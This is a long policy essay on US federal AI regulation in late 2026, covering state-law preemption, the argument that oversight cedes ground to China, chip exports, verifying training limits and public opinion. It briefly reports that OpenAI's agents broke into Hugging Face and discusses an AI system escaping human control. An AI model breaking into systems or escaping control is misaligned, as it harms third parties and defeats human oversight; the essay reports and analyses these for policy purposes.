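The industry mainly wants Congress to preempt state laws, and once companies have that, they have much less reason to help pass anything else. Supporters of oversight therefore want major concessions in return for agreeing to preemption. More than 50 advocacy groups have asked Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who would refuse to override stronger state laws and who take no money from technology super PACs (Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

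### Attempts to override the states

The first serious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass such budget bills with a simple majority rather than 60 votes, but the moratorium had to be connected to the budget, so the Senate version tied it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

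The senators were less united than that result suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, its remaining supporters had nothing to gain from voting on the losing side, and Cruz himself voted for removal. But the vote showed that a ban on state laws, with no federal safeguards to replace them, couldn't pass even a Republican Senate.

Republican leaders in the House then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes it almost every year. President Trump supported the plan, but members of both parties objected, and the leaders dropped it in early December 2025.

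Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Butler replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can make one expensive to keep through lawsuits and lost grants.

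Colorado may be an example. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removes many important requirements for safety and testing. The lawsuits probably had some effect, but legislators also had to satisfy the law's critics within Colorado.

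In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC disputes that the agency has this power, and a court would have to decide.

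The leading House bill moved away from a ceiling, and Trahan's November outline would make it a floor. With a floor, someone has to decide whether state or federal law is more protective, which can be difficult. For example, a state might require a yearly audit by a very strict auditor while federal law required continuous checks by a more lenient one. A floor also gives the industry little of what it wanted. Trahan may lose the support of Obernolte and the Republican senators her bill would need if she keeps the floor, but she may lose Democrats if she drops it.

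### What changes in January 2027

| Obstacle | In 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House agenda | Republican Speaker chooses what gets a vote | Democratic Speaker chooses |
| Committees | Republican chairs, including Cruz | Democratic chairs, who disagree about a new AI committee |
| Unanimous consent | One objection stops a bill | The same |
| 60-vote rule | 47 Democrats need 13 Republicans | 56 Democrats need four Republicans |
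| Veto | Trump | Trump, until January 2029 |
| Calendar | Election recess, then bills expire | Two years, but every bill starts again |
| Preemption | White House and industry seek a ceiling | The same, but the leading House bill may set a floor |

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats can now hold hearings, bring bills to the House floor and issue subpoenas. Subpoenas could partly make up for the lack of a reporting law, since a committee could demand a company's incident records without waiting for the Senate or the president. But Cruz and Paul can still object to any request for unanimous consent.

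Leading the Future has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. It may find fewer allies, because Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October.

The preemption fight could help or hinder federal rules. Democrats will hold 30 governorships in 2027 and gained full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. If those states pass strict AI laws, companies will want a national rule more and may accept stronger duties to get it. Kern expects that Democrats could hold out for better terms than the current Congress offered. That could produce a stronger law, but Democrats might also ask for more than Trump and four Republican senators will accept.

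Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats could align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers matters such as child protection and electricity prices. That would make the president more likely to sign them. But the framework's main subjects have little to do with how companies train frontier models, so the easiest AI law to pass next year might contain very little about training.

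## The argument that regulation would give China the lead

President Trump can veto any AI law until January 2029, and a reason he often gives for resisting strict rules is China. In a CBS interview in November, he said he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put the United States in "a deep second position", according to Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns*. The argument has four steps:

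1. Oversight slows American developers.
2. China doesn't slow its own developers.
3. The country that leads in AI gains a large economic and military advantage.
4. Losing that advantage would cost the United States more than oversight would save it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relies on the third step when he says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Some supporters of oversight also worry about losing the lead. Lau and colleagues report that the House's new AI caucus wants to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

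### How much time oversight would cost

The delay depends heavily on the type of oversight, and careful published estimates of it are hard to find. Disclosure takes staff time but doesn't have to hold up training. California's reporting duties have applied since January, and American companies released frontier models throughout the year. Audits can also run alongside other work, as METR's do at Anthropic. Government testing before release would take longer, and the voluntary scheme in Trump's June order allows up to 30 days. Only approval is likely to take many months, such as the six in the Alder example.

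These delays add up from one model to the next if the developer has to wait for approval before starting its next training run or using its newest model for research. If officials instead hold each release for three months while the developer trains the next model, customers get every model three months late, but the developer doesn't fall further behind each year.

### How far ahead the United States is

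Trump claimed in the same CBS interview that China was about a year behind, according to Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). But in January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate uses only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that companies haven't released.

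With a seven-month lead, a 30-day test would leave the United States about six months ahead, and a six-month approval process would leave it one month ahead. If the lead is actually four months, the approval process would put the United States two months behind. So the first step of the argument is a serious objection to slow approvals but a weak one to incident reports or audits.

Even the calculation for approvals may overestimate the loss, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models, and approvals would delay their access to those models too. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its models' abilities. Some oversight could even protect the American lead. A rule requiring developers to secure their model parameters properly would make it harder for China to catch up by stealing them.

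### What China requires of its own developers

China has binding AI rules, although Trump told CBS that "China has no guardrails" before adding that it has whatever guardrails President Xi wants. The rules mostly cover the content that AI services show the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to use lawfully obtained training data and keep banned political content out of the results. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and has to file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

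These rules affect training to some extent. Under an official technical standard, companies should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. But the checks are mostly for illegal content, and would do little to show whether a model could break into a computer network. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. No Chinese rule appears to require approval for a training run or to set a compute threshold.

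The second step is therefore roughly right about frontier training, but wrong if it means that China leaves its developers alone. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier while complying with rules on public AI services that are in some ways stricter than American federal law. The government can also stop a company without a specific AI law. In 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock-market debut two days before it was due. Xi could probably stop a training run quickly if it worried him enough, but nobody outside his government knows what would.

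### When each government would wait for the other

A lead in AI is worth much less if the leader can't control what it builds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette. If an American system escaped human control and caused a global catastrophe, a seven-month lead would mostly have made the catastrophe happen earlier.

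Suppose each government chooses between strict oversight of training and racing ahead without it. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 30 points and the other loses 30. A catastrophe would cost each country 400 points, whoever caused it. The chance of one is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second:

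| | China oversees | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US oversees** | −20, −20 | −90, −30 |
| **US races** | −30, −90 | −80, −80 |

For example, if the United States oversees training while China races, the United States loses 30 points from falling behind and 0.15 × 400 = 60 from the risk of catastrophe, for a total payoff of −90.

In this table, each government does best by matching the other's choice. The United States prefers racing (−80) to oversight (−90) if China races, but oversight (−20) to racing (−30) if China chooses oversight. Both governments would be much better off if both chose oversight than if both raced, but each would wait for evidence that the other was really doing it.

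The result depends on the size of the catastrophe. At 200 points, each government would race regardless of what the other did, and both would end up at −40 instead of the −10 they would get with joint oversight. At 800 points, the United States would gain by overseeing training alone, because cutting the risk by 5 percentage points would save it 0.05 × 800 = 40 points, more than the 30 it would lose by falling behind. With these probabilities, a government gains by acting alone if the loss from a catastrophe is more than 600 points, or 20 times the loss from falling behind.

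Trump and his critics seem to disagree mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing the lead to China. He told CBS that the risk was "not nearly as real as they talk" and could be managed, while falling behind China would be an "unbelievable disadvantage". Given those beliefs, racing makes sense. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely, or would be vastly worse than coming second, could accept everything he says about China and still want strict American oversight.

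Weaker measures can be worthwhile even if the danger is moderate and China does nothing. Suppose a duty to report incidents reduced the United States' advantage by one point and lowered the risk by half a percentage point. If the harm is valued at the original 400 points, the expected benefit would be 0.005 × 400 = 2 points, twice the loss in advantage.

### Where the argument is strongest

The China argument is most convincing against a slow approval system when AI is speeding up AI research. If progress became twice as fast, as in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a seven-month lead would equal 14 months of progress at the normal rate. The United States could then lose much of its lead during a three-month ban on using the newest model internally, and China could reach dangerous capabilities first, with whatever safeguards it chose.

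A lead is also useful for safety. A developer that is seven months ahead can stop for a month to fix a problem and still be ahead, but one that is level with its rivals will find it harder to stop. The United States might also negotiate better terms with China if it were ahead. Supporters of strict oversight need an answer to this, and the best one is probably to reserve long reviews for training runs that show warning signs and to hire enough officials to do the reviews quickly.

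But a lead helps with safety only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. If the United States is unwilling to give up any of its lead to do so, it gets none of this benefit.

### Selling chips to China

The US government has approved sales to China of the chips it needs to catch up, which suggests that American policy does not rest mainly on staying ahead of China. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump attached a 25% fee, and the rules required third-party review, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent.

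That is a lot of computing power. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use about 40% of that. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, together they could perform

150,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

At that rate, Tencent could complete Alder's entire training run in about 23 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. But the administration was prepared to allow the sales, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the United States can't spare a few weeks for safety tests.

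Defenders say the sales keep foreign customers dependent on American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares chip controls with the satellite export rules he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to do without American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

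The satellite example is a reasonable caution, but it may not apply well to China. Bessent says Chinese companies ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply of chips. If China is determined to replace American chips, selling it more of them would help its developers in the meantime without keeping them dependent for long.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opposed the sales from the start. In January, according to Newsmax, he told Trump's adviser David Sacks that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to the president, but that he himself advised against them. That month his committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say in chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

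The bill gained momentum in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing called the spying claim a smear. On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted the use of overseas data centres to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip measures in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

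- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation beyond the H200. Accounts differ on whether the ban is permanent or lasts at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including by Dutch and Japanese companies.

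Congress had not passed the defence bill by then, though it has passed one every year for decades. In 2025 Nvidia got a similar measure removed with the White House's backing. This time the administration gave lawmakers technical advice but did not endorse the three bills, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

These bills are more consistent with the China argument than the chip sales were, because they would slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones. They also weaken the case against oversight. If chip controls added three months to the American lead, the United States could use those months for safety reviews and still have as large a lead over China as before.

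### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, where China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry (24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*). They held another session on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, led by Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House promised that the next exchange would happen by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

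The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety, while Trump said he opposed global regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Officials had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it isn't clear whether that round took place.

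Bessent expected the dialogue to include methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful, but it would fall far short of a joint limit on training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

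Even the warning channel would need some domestic oversight. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports.

### Checking a limit on training

Either government would need a way to check that the other was keeping to a joint limit before it stopped waiting. Suppose they banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP. At the same 40% efficiency, a country would need about 160,000 H200s running for six months to break the ban. If each used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the data centre would draw about 240 megawatts. Satellites and electricity records could probably reveal a site that large, though not what its chips were computing.

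Better training methods would make cheating easier to hide. If efficiency tripled every year, training an equally capable model two years later would take only about 18,000 chips. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit and track smaller sites. They would also need rules for training runs spread across several sites and for reinforcement learning, which can be harder to distinguish from ordinary use of a model.

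The most practical first step is probably to count chips as they leave the factory and track them to data centres. The Chip Security Act would help with American chips sent abroad, but not with those that stay in the United States or those that Huawei makes. China would have to let inspectors count Huawei's chips, and the United States would have to accept similar checks at home. Both would worry about spying, so they would need methods that protect secrets, such as the chip challenges Belfield describes.

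The United States would also need to know what its own companies were training. No federal rule currently requires them to report a training run in advance, so if China asked for proof of American compliance, the government could offer little beyond the companies' word.

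## Why people assume regulation is unlikely, and how that assumption has fared

People who expect no strict AI law in the United States now usually cite Congress and China. But in 2022, before most politicians had given the subject much thought, many people who worried about AI risk had already decided that slowing AI down wasn't worth attempting. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace collected their reasons and tried to answer them. She argued that people had dismissed the idea too quickly, but didn't claim that any particular measure would work.

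### The reasons people gave in 2022

Some people thought that if safety campaigners slowed American companies, or the more careful ones, less careful developers would build advanced AI first. Others thought it was hopeless to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public. Some thought regulators understood too little to write useful rules, and some worried about betraying friends who worked at AI companies.

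Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, made the clearest political prediction. He expected that an attempt to slow research towards human-level AI through regulation "would fail", because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies.

Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also mostly avoided cloning humans, without any explicit agreement. Her examples show that such restraint has precedents. But her list is selective, since she was looking for technologies that people had slowed, and few of them had companies as rich as today's AI developers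 behind them.

She was also more hopeful about persuasion. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and some of them were already fairly worried. She suspected that the firmest sceptics were intellectuals close to the AI safety community. To the objection that regulators are ignorant, she replied that badly aimed rules slow things down all the time. That is a good answer for someone who only wants delay, but making training runs safer requires fairly well-aimed rules.

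More broadly, Grace objected to a double standard. People had spent some fifteen years trying to work out how to make a superintelligent machine safe, an extraordinarily ambitious project, yet they rejected political coordination as unrealistic, which she called a "can't do attitude".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was pessimistic for a different reason. In passages Grace quotes, he argued that even if the leading laboratories stopped, another company would build the dangerous system perhaps a year later, and that only a complete halt to hardware and software progress everywhere would do more than delay it. Someone could accept this argument and still expect governments to pass many AI laws.

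### Three different claims

When people say that regulation is unlikely, they may mean that no law will pass, that no law strong enough will pass, or that none will pass in time. Suppose someone gives a law a 60% chance of passing, thinks half of such laws would be strong enough, and thinks a third of the strong ones would come in time. That person could say both that regulation is likely (60%) and that adequate regulation is unlikely (10%). In many arguments about whether regulation is realistic, people probably mean different things by "regulation".

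The claim that no law will pass is already false for the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, though Congress has not passed one.

Whether the claim about strength is true depends on what would be strong enough. If the standard is government approval before a training run, no law anywhere meets it. Even milder restrictions have had trouble becoming law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York removed a ban on unreasonably risky deployments from its RAISE Act. But a pessimist can raise the standard whenever a law passes and say the law was too weak, so a fair prediction has to specify the standard in advance.

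Grace noticed a related habit of treating a rule as worthless if it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a weak law would cut it to 9% and a strong law to 4%. The weak law would achieve only a sixth of what the strong one would, but reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is still a large benefit.

The best objection to passing a weak law is that it may make a strong one look unnecessary. Suppose the strong law has a 30% chance if nothing else passes. Waiting for it then cuts the risk by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points on average. Passing the weak law first cuts the risk by 1 point, plus another 5 if the strong law follows. In this example, passing the weak law first is better as long as the strong law's chance stays above 16%, so it can be worth doing even if it makes the strong law much less likely.

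The claim about timing is the hardest to test, because it depends on when AI becomes dangerous enough to need the law. Past legislation gives some idea of how long regulation takes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could fine the developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, more than five years later. California took less than two years to go from the introduction of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53, a much weaker law.

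Most voters in a January 2026 Fox News poll thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was more hopeful in June. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that there was "still time to govern it democratically", but complained that Congress doesn't legislate any faster when technology speeds up.

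### The record since 2022

In 2023, the pessimists about regulation seemed to be wrong. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In October, President Biden ordered companies to report large training runs, and in November governments from around the world met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Byrnes had expected politicians to resist restraining AI research, but within a year many were openly discussing it.

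Efforts to regulate AI then suffered several setbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the House voted in May 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years. Someone who judged only by the latest news would have stopped assuming regulation was unlikely in late 2023, assumed it again by spring 2025, and doubted it again that September, when Newsom signed SB 53.

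It is more useful to compare what people expected at the time with what happened:

| Date | Expectation or promise | Position in early December 2026 | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Byrnes: regulation to slow AI research would fail | No law has clearly slowed a frontier training run | Pessimists |
| 2022 | Grace: convincing people of the danger isn't that hard | Most Americans want more regulation, but few vote on it | Optimists, partly |
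| July 2023 | White House: voluntary commitments to last until similar regulation is in force | No federal statute | Pessimists |
| 2024 | EU: duties for general-purpose models from 2025, enforcement from 2026 | Both started on time | Optimists |
| 2024 | Britain's Labour Party: binding rules for the most powerful models | No frontier bill | Pessimists |
| September 2024 | Newsom, after his veto: work with legislators on another bill | Signed SB 53 a year later | Optimists |
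| June 2026 | Trahan: expiry date for the ban on state laws assumes passage in 2026 | Bill still in committee | Pessimists, barring a last-minute vote |
| September 2026 | Senator Kennedy: a large AI bill is impossible before the midterms | None passed | Pessimists |

The pessimists' predictions were most accurate for the US federal government and the UK, and the optimists' for the EU and California. But this comparison uses only eight statements, and choosing different ones could change the result. Several are promises rather than forecasts, and none included a probability. The blogger lc's prediction that a major disaster would lead to severe limits on AI research remains untested because no laboratory has caused one.

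Byrnes's forecast has held up better than his reasoning. Crowell & Moring report that Abdul El-Sayed, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, won a Senate seat in Michigan, and that William Lawrence, who had called for a pause in AI development, won a House seat there. Businesses aren't united against regulation either. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from a group of business leaders, the Leadership Now Project, that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. So it clearly isn't true that "everyone" objects to slowing AI down, though enough people with the power to block a slowdown might.

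His other prediction, about making enemies, was partly right. OpenAI's president helped fund a political network that opposes state AI rules, but some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees have publicly supported the proposed superintelligence ban.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, but that now looks too hopeful. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies agreed that the industry should slow its pace, yet so far this has led to separate pauses, mostly of a few weeks, and no joint limit.

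If something hasn't happened in n years, a simple statistical rule puts its chance of happening in the next year at roughly 1 ÷ (n + 2). Counting from 2023, and treating 2026 as a fourth year without a federal frontier law, gives a chance of 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, for 2027. Counting from 2019 gives 10%. The rule ignores everything specific to 2027, including the new majorities in Congress, so it is only a starting point. But it shows that four years without a law are fairly weak evidence that Congress will never act.

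### What the public wants

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults between February 17 and March 20 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of these, 65% said too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said too little.

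Between June 16 and July 19, they put the same question to 1,320 people, most of whom had also taken part in the spring. This time 68% said too little, including 58% of Republicans. The increase could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most Americans therefore wanted more regulation before the best-known incident of the year became public, and the survey can't show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

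Older polls, going back to at least 2023, also found majority support for regulation. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, lists a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than in a similar poll a year earlier. It also lists an April 2025 poll in which 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. The questions differ too much to combine these numbers into a trend, since someone can want AI regulation and still think the government has done enough.

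People also mean different things by "regulate". When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects over the next ten years, 69% of respondents expected harm to privacy, 61% to children's safety online and 58% to jobs. A parent who worries about chatbots and a researcher who worries about runaway agents might both say there is too little regulation, but they want quite different laws.

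Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in a February 2026 survey, more Democrats than Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. Democratic voters are also the ones who most want regulation, so support for rules doesn't always come with trust in the government to write them. Democrats' greater doubt probably reflects who was in office at the time.

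### Support and salience

Support is whether people favour a policy, and salience is how much they care about it compared with other things. Two polls from November 2026 show how much support and salience can differ. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (Free Press Journal) describes the same question as also covering AI. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan as saying that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in his firm's survey, at 1%.

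These results don't necessarily conflict. A voter who rates issues one at a time can call several of them major, but if asked which one mattered most, the same voter will usually name something like the cost of living rather than AI. Buchanan's respondents did put AI companies and data centres among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies, but that question was based on the premise that some industry deserved a crackdown.

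A legislator can fairly safely ignore majority opinion on an issue that few voters treat as a priority. In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 1% of them, or 3,000 people, vote mainly on AI. If half of those people would otherwise support the incumbent, and that half switches to the challenger over a blocked safety bill, the incumbent loses 1,500 votes and the challenger gains 1,500. The margin changes by one percentage point, which matters only in a close race. An $8 million campaign from an AI super PAC might well worry the incumbent more.

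Data centres are different because people can see them and may pay for them. In a Politico poll cited by RealClearPolling, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bills. Opposition rose quickly, from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys, while views on regulation barely changed.

Little of this opposition is about how companies train models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked for reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Voters could act on these concerns through local ballot measures, and sided against development in 40 of 41, but there is no ballot measure on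 the internal use of unreleased models.

The parties' average views on AI safety seem fairly close. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found the party averages close on safety and regulation. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, but it is hard to tell whether this hurt their chances without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were boosters too.

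AI regulation had majority public support and some agreement between the parties, but few members of Congress feared losing their seats if they did nothing. A bill also had to get through the committees, the filibuster, a likely veto and the fight over state laws. A bill on an issue few voters prioritize can get past these obstacles if nobody objects strongly, but AI regulation had strong opponents. Background checks for gun buyers failed despite even higher public support, about nine in ten.

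### How the assumption can fulfil itself

People who believe a law can't pass may stop working for it. Suppose a law has a 10% chance of passing if few people work for it and a 35% chance if many do, and that people join only if they think the chance is at least 25%. If everyone starts out believing the chance is 10%, few join and they are right. They would also be right if they all started out believing it was 35%, because many would join. Experience would support either estimate, so past failures can't show by themselves that trying was hopeless.

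Advocates may also ask for less than they could get. This is hard to prove, because asking for less is sometimes a sensible response to defeat. After the governor vetoed his stricter bill, Scott Wiener wrote the milder SB 53, which became law. Senator Kennedy kept his kill switch bill narrow because he thought a larger one was impossible, but a single senator still blocked it. Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One thinks advocates should ask for more. At the webinar Mills reported on, he said "we need to go big" and called for a dedicated agency to evaluate AI systems before deployment.

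The assumption that regulation is unlikely affects what companies prepare for. Anthropic cited the lack of federal consensus on regulation when it dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. A developer that expects no rules has little reason to build the logs and controls an inspector would need. If a bill is then introduced, the developer can truthfully say that complying would be slow and expensive, which gives legislators a reason to weaken the bill.

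The assumption's least visible effect may be on research. Researchers who expect no rules will tend to look for safety methods that demand so little of companies that they adopt them voluntarily. Companies are less likely to volunteer for a measure like OpenAI's August monitoring, with its 20% computing overhead. A company in a close race might refuse it, but a regulator could require it of everyone. If researchers neglect such methods, the regulator will have fewer tested measures to require, and critics will be right that nobody knows what a good rule would contain. The simplest race models leave out governments, so their results are not evidence that governments will stay out.

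The Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto remain obstacles however hopeful campaigners are, and a campaign that ignored them would waste a lot of effort. The assumption that regulation is unlikely probably matters most where the obstacles are weaker, such as in state legislatures, or before a crisis, when someone has to prepare a bill that may not pass for years.

### Planning for the worst case

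A researcher can plan for a world without regulation while thinking that regulation is quite possible. Suppose one project is worth 10 units if a strong law passes and nothing otherwise, while another is worth 4 either way. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the first project is worth 3 on average, so the second is better. The first is better only if the chance exceeds 40%. This is a good reason for many people to work on safeguards that companies can use voluntarily.

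The reply works better for one person than for a whole field. If 95 of 100 researchers already work on methods that need no law, the next one may find easier and more valuable problems in work that depends on a law, such as how to check a safety case or verify that a training run has stopped. Some of that work also makes a law more likely, an effect the calculation leaves out because it treats the 30% as fixed. Much other useful work, such as better security for model parameters or better tests for dangerous abilities, would help under any set of rules.

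Having no law may not be the worst outcome, since Congress could pass a bad one in a hurry after an accident, with no tested draft available and few people who know how to inspect a training run. Preparing for that costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it makes sense even for someone who thinks a good law is unlikely. Prudence may justify working on plans that need no law, but it doesn't justify telling legislators and donors that a law is impossible, because that forecast can be self-fulfilling.
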